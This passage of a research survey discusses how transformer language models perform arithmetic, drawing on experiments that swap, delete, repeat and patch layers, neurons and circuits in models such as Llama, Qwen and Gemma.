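Let $A(h)$ be what layer A adds to the vector $h$. Running A and then B gives

$$h + A(h) + B(h + A(h)),$$

while running B first gives

$$h + B(h) + A(h + B(h)).$$

Swapping two layers tests whether they commute as functions, meaning that they give the same result in either order. They do if each layer adds the same thing whether or not the other has already run.

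In the two-layer model that Exoo and colleagues trained, the layers have to run in a fixed order, even though addition is commutative (7 + 5 equals 5 + 7). The second layer uses labels from the first to fetch the numbers that it adds. If the layers ran in the opposite order, the second would run before the labels existed.

We can't infer how a model treats swapped operands from its tolerance for swapped layers. Suppose a model computes 59 − 36 = 23 with one layer that favours numbers near 23 and another that favours numbers ending in 3. If both layers read the operands directly, either can run first, even though 59 − 36 and 36 − 59 have different answers.

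### Which layers can a model do without?

An early test in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) deleted one layer at a time. The first layer was crucial, but deleting any other barely changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared deleting layers with swapping neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. On ordinary text, the models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions, and changes to the middle layers did the least damage. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, probably because that layer converts the fixed code for each token into a form that the rest of the model can use. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in some models, though GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions.

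Swapping middle layers did less damage than deleting them, so these layers must still contribute something useful when they run out of order. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that certain operations in the forward pass "are commutative", a claim about layers rather than arithmetic, and add that this needs more experiments. The layers commute only approximately, and a layer that changes the vector very little would pass a swap test whatever it does.

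*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) made larger changes to a band of layers around the middle of Llama 2 7B, widening the band step by step. On average across several benchmarks, shuffling the layers in the band did less damage than reversing them, and reversing them did less damage than deleting them. Reversal may be worse than shuffling because it puts every pair of layers in the wrong order, while a shuffle leaves about half of the pairs in the right order.

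Replacing the whole band of middle layers with copies of the centre layer did by far the most damage. The model soon did no better than guessing, so the middle layers are not interchangeable. Sun and colleagues found that repeating one layer pushed the vectors away from the range that the middle layers normally share, whereas deleting layers left them within it.

Running the band in parallel did less damage than deleting it but more than reversing it. This comparison is complicated because Sun and colleagues averaged the layers' outputs, so with ten layers in parallel, each one's contribution shrinks to a tenth of its usual size. Feeding the average back through the same layers several times helped a lot, and the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only once they receive the right input from others.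 The extra rounds may also just restore the size lost to averaging.

Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters lost performance at a similar rate when the same share of their layers was missing. Pythia 6.9B was more fragile, especially when its layers were out of order.

### Does mathematics suffer more?

For most of these changes, Sun and colleagues found the steepest declines on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and ARC, a set of science exam questions. When the layers ran in parallel, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. They conclude that mathematics depends more on the order of layers than tasks such as choosing a plausible ending for a story do. In one example with a few layers in parallel, Llama 2 chose the right calculations for a shopping problem but wrote that 42 × 3 is 142.

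But the benchmarks also differ in format. On GSM8K, the model writes out a solution, so the altered layers affect every forward pass, and one wrong number can make the final answer wrong. In the story task, the model only has to give the right ending a higher probability than the others.

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that which layers seem to matter depends on how the models are tested. They deleted layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested both models on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. When they scored the models by the probabilities they gave to the possible answers, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write an answer to the same kind of question, deleting middle and deep layers also caused large drops in performance.

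But the need to write out an answer can't be the whole explanation. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores for mathematics and code, while scores for summarising articles, which also requires writing, stayed largely stable.

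They then tested arithmetic without any written steps. They asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only whether the model scored the right digit above the other nine. Across 200 such problems, Llama's accuracy dropped substantially when they removed a layer near the middle. Broadly the same layers mattered for GSM8K, which suggests that many of the errors in the written solutions come from the arithmetic itself. Because each problem has two operations, the test doesn't show whether the model lost the ability to add, to subtract, or to use the first result in the second step.

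### Layers that stay critical after further training

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, zeroed each layer of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in turn. The layers critical for mathematics were layer 23 of 28 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 of 32 in Llama (counting from 0). Zeroing one of these layers reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by 60% to 80%. On trivia questions, the largest drops were 10% to 30%, and no layer stood out.

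The critical layers were the same in four versions of each model: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model (distillation), and one trained by reinforcement learning. They were also the same at every level of difficulty. Further training evidently improves these models' mathematics without changing which layers matter most for it.

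Song and colleagues conclude instead that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly over the layers. Their distilled Llama was slightly less sensitive to the loss of deep layers, but losing early or middle layers still hurt it badly. The two findings are compatible, since the most important layers can stay the same while others become a little less important. Song and colleagues also found critical layers at 6, 23 and 35 in Qwen3 8B, so the positions don't carry over from one generation of Qwen models to the next. Layer 35 is the model's last, so the calculation is unlikely to start there, but the model may well need that layer to write its answer.

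Retraining repairs only part of the damage from removing many layers. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from models in three families. On average, accuracy on the one-digit problems fell from 72.5% to 29% (guessing would get about 10%). Training the shortened models on text that the full models had written raised accuracy to 51.1%, recovering about half of the loss.

Shrestha and colleagues also retrained shortened models directly on solutions to GSM8K problems. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before the removal, and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. More training might restore more accuracy, but Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed, still did far worse than the original at one-digit arithmetic after nearly 100 billion tokens of further training. The researchers treat this result only as suggestive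 because Minitron's developers chose the layers and the training data differently.

### Does the calculation sit in the critical layers?

The critical layers are close to where other methods place important steps. Llama's layer 15 is at about the depth where the restricted model in *All for One* brings its operands to the last token. Removing only the attention from Llama's layer 18 had little effect, but removing only that layer's MLP did about as much damage as removing the whole layer. Goodfire locates an addition module in the same layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, patching changed the answer to a product between layers 22 and 24, on either side of the critical layer 23. Because these findings agree, the critical layers probably handle operands or results.

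Errors in arithmetic after a layer is deleted don't show that the layer does the calculating. Deletion removes the layer at every token position at once, so the layer may have fetched the operands, computed something from them, or passed on a result from an earlier layer. Without layer 23, Qwen wrote that 120 / 0.4 is 2400 (it is 300), and without layer 15, Llama wrote that 20/8 is 4. Both models wrote fluently and chose sensible operations, but their mistakes don't show which of these the missing layer did. Llama may have divided badly, or it may have lost track of the 8, since 4 is the right answer to 20/5.

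Deleting a layer can also cause damage that isn't specific to numbers. Later layers were trained on vectors that include the deleted layer's contribution, and without it they may receive vectors unlike any in training. The first layer is the clearest example. Deleting it ruins arithmetic along with everything else, so the loss of arithmetic doesn't show that the first layer does the calculation.

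Qwen's layer 23 also matters for more than mathematics. Shrestha and colleagues found that deleting it caused a sharp rise in unmatched brackets when the model wrote code. Closing brackets involves keeping track of how many are open, so the layer might do something that both tasks require. Or it might be necessary for precise work of any kind.

Replacing the layer's output with its average over many sums would help separate these possibilities, because later layers would still receive vectors in a fairly familiar range. If accuracy fell just as far, the layer must supply information specific to each sum. It would still take patching between problems with the same answer to tell whether that information is an operand or a result.

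Nor does a harmless deletion show that a layer plays no part in arithmetic, since several MLPs seem to contribute to the same sum.

### Running layers twice

If a model does badly because it has too few layers, running some of them twice might help. Sun and colleagues repeated layers of Llama 2 7B two or three times, and the result was always worse than the unmodified model.

*LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026), a blog post by an independent researcher, reports success with repeating layers in a larger model, the 80-layer Qwen2-72B. Ng tried every possible block of consecutive layers, 3,240 in all, running one block twice in each version of the model. Each version had to answer 16 arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of a 14-digit number, without writing out any working, and predict how strongly people would feel certain emotions in a social scene. Repeating layers 45 to 51 gave the best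 combined result on the two tests.

Repeating this block in a fine-tuned version of the model put that version first on a public leaderboard of open models. The model's scores rose by 8.16% on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark and by 17.72% on a reasoning benchmark, but fell by 2.05% on an instruction-following test. Ng chose the block without using any of the leaderboard's tests, so the result is good evidence that repetition helped this model.

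Repeating a single layer almost always made Qwen2-72B worse, so Ng infers that the seven layers form an indivisible circuit. The arithmetic results for that model don't support such a sharp boundary. Repeating almost any block that ended before about layer 60 improved the arithmetic score, and a narrow region stood out mainly on the emotion test. The results for GLM-4.7 fit Ng's idea better, because repeating a block that started at layer 35 improved arithmetic only if the block ended between about layers 43 and 46.

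Ng also gave partial credit for inexact answers, so a model that leaves off the last digit of a seven-digit answer still scores about 0.86 out of 1. Repeating a layer may help without adding a reasoning step. The operands stay in the residual stream, so a layer that reads them and writes their sum would write the same sum again on its second run. This would strengthen the signal for that sum without making the sum more accurate, although a stronger signal could still prevent some errors.

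Ng's follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, tested Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. On the original 16 questions, repeating the best block for arithmetic raised the score by 0.12, or about two more right answers. Ng then tested 397 of the most promising arrangements on 120 arithmetic questions. The four with the best results for their size improved the arithmetic score by only 0.018 to 0.028, and the emotion score by 0.09 to 0.10.

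One of those four repeated only layer 33 and achieved most of the gain of the larger blocks. Ng sees the follow-up as confirming that models contain circuits, but the layer 33 result is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that a circuit works only as a whole.

#### Attempts to repeat the result

Other hobbyists have reported gains, mostly on small tests. In *I replicated David Ng's RYS method on consumer AMD GPUs* (2026), repeating layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B raised its score on 50 GSM8K problems from 24 to 32. *One Layer, +12%* compares 667 arrangements of Qwen3-4B on Ng's 16 questions. With so many arrangements and so few questions, the best score is probably partly due to luck.

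Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, ran a larger test, with 250 questions on mathematics and other reasoning.

| Model | Normal | With a repeated block | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |

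Panuganti concludes that repetition helps small models and harms those with 7 billion parameters or more. However, several of these changes are small enough that they could be due to chance, and the test included no model as large as Ng's. Short tests can also be misleading. On a small set of reasoning questions, repeating three early layers raised Mistral's accuracy from 29.4% to 70.6%, but the model did worse on the 250 questions.

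The studies also differ on which layers are best to repeat. Panuganti finds the useful blocks in roughly the first quarter of the layers and at the very end, whereas Ng finds them around the middle. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (2025), Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar repeated only the attention parts and often got the best results from the initial layers. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), middle blocks were usually the best ones to repeat, but those models had some training with the repeated block, so their layers could adapt to their own output.

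In models that weren't trained to repeat layers, the gains from repetition on broader tests have been small. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports "modest but consistent" gains from a method that blends the repeated output with earlier vectors to keep it stable. *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026) searched for better ways of repeating layers in Qwen3-4B and gained 1.67 percentage points, mainly on questions that require a lot of knowledge. There is little evidence that repetition helps these models with arithmetic in particular.

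Panuganti found that repeating a block that starts at layer 23 of Qwen2.5 7B cut the model's mathematics score by 33.1%, while its score on a short reasoning test stayed at 100%. Removing layer 23 also hurts that model's mathematics more than removing any other layer. If layer 23 refined an approximate answer, running it twice should have helped or at least done little harm. More likely, the later layers depend on it running exactly once. That would explain both results, but it would not show what layer 23 computes.

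## Is the machinery shared, and is it separate from language?

To learn whether a model uses the same components for different numerical tasks, researchers locate the components for one task and test them on another. A model might have one adder for sums, dates and word problems, or a separate set of components for each. Deleting or repeating a layer can't distinguish these possibilities because it affects everything that layer does.

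### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, Goodfire's study of the addition module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, found that the model uses ordinary addition to work out that six months after August is February. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. Its vectors for the months lie on a circle, so it could in principle move six steps around that circle instead.

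The study looked for 8 to 16 directions in the last token's 4,096-dimensional vector that would change the answer in a predicted way when swapped between two prompts. Just before the layer 18 MLP, swaps could replace the month or the number of months separately. Just after it, the success rate for replacing the month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swaps could replace the result instead. The pattern was similar for weekdays and hours. In plain sums, swaps could replace a single operand only 62% to 64% of the time even before this MLP, so the model may have begun to combine the numbers earlier.

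A search for directions that change the answer may find some that the model doesn't normally use. The tests between tasks are more convincing because the researchers fitted each task's directions separately before patching from one task to another. Patching the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made Llama answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Patching from "six months after August" into a sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. If answers that were exactly 100 too high are counted as correct, it gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Totals of 3 and 15 both mean March but produced different numbers, so layer 18 must hold the total before the model converts it to a month.

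Converting the total to a month seems to be the harder part. Llama got every month question right when the total was at most 12, but only 55% when it was higher. Even when it gave the wrong month, patching often revealed the right total, such as 30 for twenty months after October.

The study identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the neurons there, that write to the directions for the sum. The table shows Llama's accuracy after zeroing these neurons, and after zeroing all the others in the MLP.

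| Task | Normal | 28 neurons zeroed | All others zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

Zeroing neurons can itself do damage, but zeroing the other 99.8% did far less harm, so these 28 matter for all four tasks. The model still did much better than chance without them, so other layers probably contribute too.

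The neurons fall into groups that follow different periods, as expected if they use Fourier features. To test this, the researchers fitted circles to ordinary sums, then moved a calendar question's position on each circle to the position for a different total. The answers shifted as predicted, but only after the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. A change that large may overwhelm the later layers, and even then, it mostly failed on "three months after January". The evidence that Llama reuses one adder is stronger than the evidence that the circles alone carry its result, because the patching between tasks used values from real prompts and the ablations didn't involve the circles.

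The weekday results are also hard to interpret. The patching results fit a numbering in which Monday is 5, but moving positions on the circles worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers chose both numberings after seeing the results, and they admit they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. They also tested only addition, so the module may not handle subtraction questions such as "four months before July".

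### Calculation and grammar

People with severe damage to their grammar can sometimes still do arithmetic, which suggests that the brain handles grammar and arithmetic separately. Kisako and colleagues looked for a similar separation in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and three sizes of Qwen3. Their ten tasks included calculating from digits or from number words, spelling out an expression, finding the first term to calculate, and choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet".

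For each task, they scored the connections between the model's components and kept the top 2.5% as the circuit. They then compared circuits by overlap and transfer. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Transfer measures how well one task's circuit can do another task. The model runs the second task, but every connection outside the first task's circuit gets its value from a prompt with a different answer. A score of 100% means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0% means it does no better than the model does on the other prompt.

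Most circuits overlapped little. The overlap was relatively high between the circuits for calculating from digits and calculating from words, but not between those for calculating an expression and spelling it out. The ability a task requires therefore explains the overlap better than the task's vocabulary does.

But low overlap is weak evidence that two tasks are independent. If two circuits of 1,000 connections share 100, their overlap is 100/1,900, or about 5%. Those 100 might include the connections that bring the operands to the last token, which both tasks need, but they count the same as 100 minor ones. A connection also counts as unshared if it ranks just inside the top 2.5% for one task and just outside it for the other. Transfer avoids these problems by testing what a circuit can do. The table shows some of the scores for Qwen3-8B.

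| Circuit | Calculating from digits | Calculating from words | Spelling out | Choosing "is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating from digits | 60% | 53% | 40% | −1% |
| Calculating from words | 61% | 57% | 57% | −1% |
| Spelling out | 48% | 42% | 98% | 10% |
| Choosing "is" or "are" | 24% | 23% | 6% | 113% |

The two calculation circuits are nearly interchangeable, and neither helps with grammar at all. The separation is less clean in the other direction, since the grammar circuit gets 24% on calculation, which is 40% of the calculation circuit's score. A comparison with random connections would help to show whether that result is meaningful. In Gemma 2 2B, the grammar circuit gets only 2% on calculation.

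The spelling circuit does surprisingly well at calculation. Kisako and colleagues suspect that spelling needs fewer connections than the 2.5% in its circuit, and that the extra ones happen to help with arithmetic. When they used the smallest circuits that scored 85% on their own tasks, the spelling circuits transferred less well. That may be partly because a smaller circuit preserves less of everything the model does.

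Two of the tasks, finding the first term to calculate and finding the main word of the innermost phrase in "many students study", were meant to bring arithmetic and language as close together as possible. In Qwen3-8B, the circuits for these tasks scored 57% and 69% on their own tasks but below 20% on each other's. The calculation circuit scored only 36% at finding the first term, so the model may not calculate by first working out the order of operations.

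Failed transfer can mislead too. If a circuit contains the model's only adder but not the connections that read number words, it will fail on "two plus five", even though the model uses the same adder for digits and number words.

### Digits, words and code

Naganna and colleagues tested only the later stage, in Llama 3 models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They intervened only on the later MLPs, leaving attention and the first 16 layers of the 8B model intact. The neurons important for symbols, word problems and Python code overlapped most when the researchers kept the top 50 to 100 in each layer, and less as they added lower-ranked ones.

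Keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer, and replacing the others with their average activations, preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction. Replacing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed that performance, while replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect. But the shared neurons don't respond identically in every format. For addition, 54% of them matched exactly the same kinds of rule, such as a range of results or a remainder, in all three formats. Across all four operations, the average was 31%.

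These models seem to do the last part of the calculation with mostly the same neurons in every format. The earlier part must differ, because the brief transfer of operands in *All for One* was enough for plain sums but failed on word problems and code.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, found much less sharing. They gave 13 models additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87% for digits, 36% for English, 18% for Spanish and 7% for Italian. They then estimated which 1% of MLP neurons mattered most in each format. On average, about 25% of the neurons for digits were also among those for English, compared with 14% for Spanish and 13% for Italian. If the sets were unrelated, the figure would be 1%.

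The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look because Naganna and colleagues identified neurons from problems that the model had answered correctly, while de Varda and colleagues also included wrong answers. If a model can't solve a sum in Italian, there may be no neurons for Italian addition to find. Answers in words were almost always wrong when the neurons for digits contributed little to them, and more often right, though far from always, when those neurons contributed more. We would expect this if the models have one adder and often fail to get number words into it. But easier problems might also engage these neurons more strongly, which would produce some of the same correlation.

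### Typed and pictured sums

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma4-12B, a Google model that accepts images, typed additions and subtractions and pictures of the same problems. The answers ranged from 0 to 99. At layer 43 of 48, they found 22 directions that control the answer in each of the four conditions.

Directions fitted to typed problems also worked on pictured ones, and vice versa, but with only 53% of the effect of directions fitted to the format being tested. Directions switched between addition and subtraction kept 77% of the effect. When the researchers rotated and rescaled the directions to fit the other format, the effect across formats rose to 91%. This suggests that the model arranges numbers in much the same way for both formats, but with a different orientation and scale. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) similarly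 reports that, across other numerical tasks, the relations between numbers stay largely the same but each task uses its own directions.

The formats might have matched only because the model was about to write the same digit. To check, Juan and colleagues split the 22 directions into 9 that control the next digit and 13 that the output step can't read. They then set the 9 to their values for one number, such as 52, and the 13 to their values for another, such as 57. The model wrote the number assigned to the 13 directions 69% of the time, so it already has the second digit when it writes the first, and stores it in those directions. Ministral-3-14B behaved the same way.

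These results concern how the model stores an answer more than how it calculates one. Layer 43 is 90% of the way through the model, and the hidden directions showed the same arrangement of numbers when the model only had to repeat a number. The model could therefore use different components to calculate typed and pictured sums and still produce the same kind of vector.

### Do different models use the same parts?

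Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and patched activations between prompts with the two numbers swapped. In four Qwen models, the most important attention heads were 61% to 67% of the way through the layers. The vectors for "yes" and "no" separated clearly along their two main directions of variation only after those heads. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the vectors began to separate at 41% and 43% of the depth, before the layers with the most important heads.

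Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models rely on a few heads, while Gemma and Llama spread the comparison over many components. Their scores support this for Gemma, where the top three heads had similar effects (0.08, 0.07 and 0.07), but not for Llama, where the top head scored 0.23 and the next 0.09. That gap is wider than in Qwen2.5 7B (0.22 and 0.13).

The early separation in Llama may not reflect a comparison either, because a single direction can show which number is larger as soon as the vector holds both. The separation may appear early only because the operands reach the last token earlier in Llama than in Qwen, as they seem to in arithmetic.

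Models may also differ in how they encode numbers. Juan and colleagues found that the directions most like Fourier features had 84% of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma4-12B, so Goodfire's account of Llama may not apply to Gemma. Models also differ in how they miscount lists, which is another reason not to generalise from one model.

### Do counting and addition share components?

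Nobody appears to have tested whether counting and arithmetic share machinery within a single pretrained model. The closest evidence on the counting side comes from *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026), which prompted Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a set number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the target length, and their combined output grew as the end of the sentence approached. The same heads are active when the model has to infer a length, for example after several DNA sequences of equal length. The geometry also matches what Gurnee and colleagues found for line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One mechanism therefore serves several kinds of counting, but in all of them the model is tracking how much text remains, not doing a sum.

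The addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B could play only a limited part in a step-by-step count. They are all in layer 18, so they can't add 1 to a total they produced at an earlier item in the same forward pass. They could still combine two partial counts at the end of a list.

A first test would be to zero those 28 neurons while the model counts short lists, and compare the damage with that from zeroing 28 random neurons in the same layer. The model should be able to count the lists and do the sums without written steps, and both tasks should have the same range of answers. Because both end in a number, the test also needs a third task, such as repeating a given number, to identify neurons that only help write the answer.

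Transferring an operation from arithmetic to counting would be a better test than copying a finished count into a sum, which would test only whether the model stores both results in the same way. Researchers could measure how the vector just before the addition neurons changes when "+ 2" replaces "+ 0" in a sum, then insert that change while the model counts five items. If the neurons can operate on a count, the model should answer 7. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) uses a similar design for other symbolic tasks, with one control that applies the wrong operation and another that applies an operation with no effect. In the counting test, these controls could be "− 2", which should give 3, and "+ 0", which should give 5. The paper also uses separate data to build and confirm the intervention.
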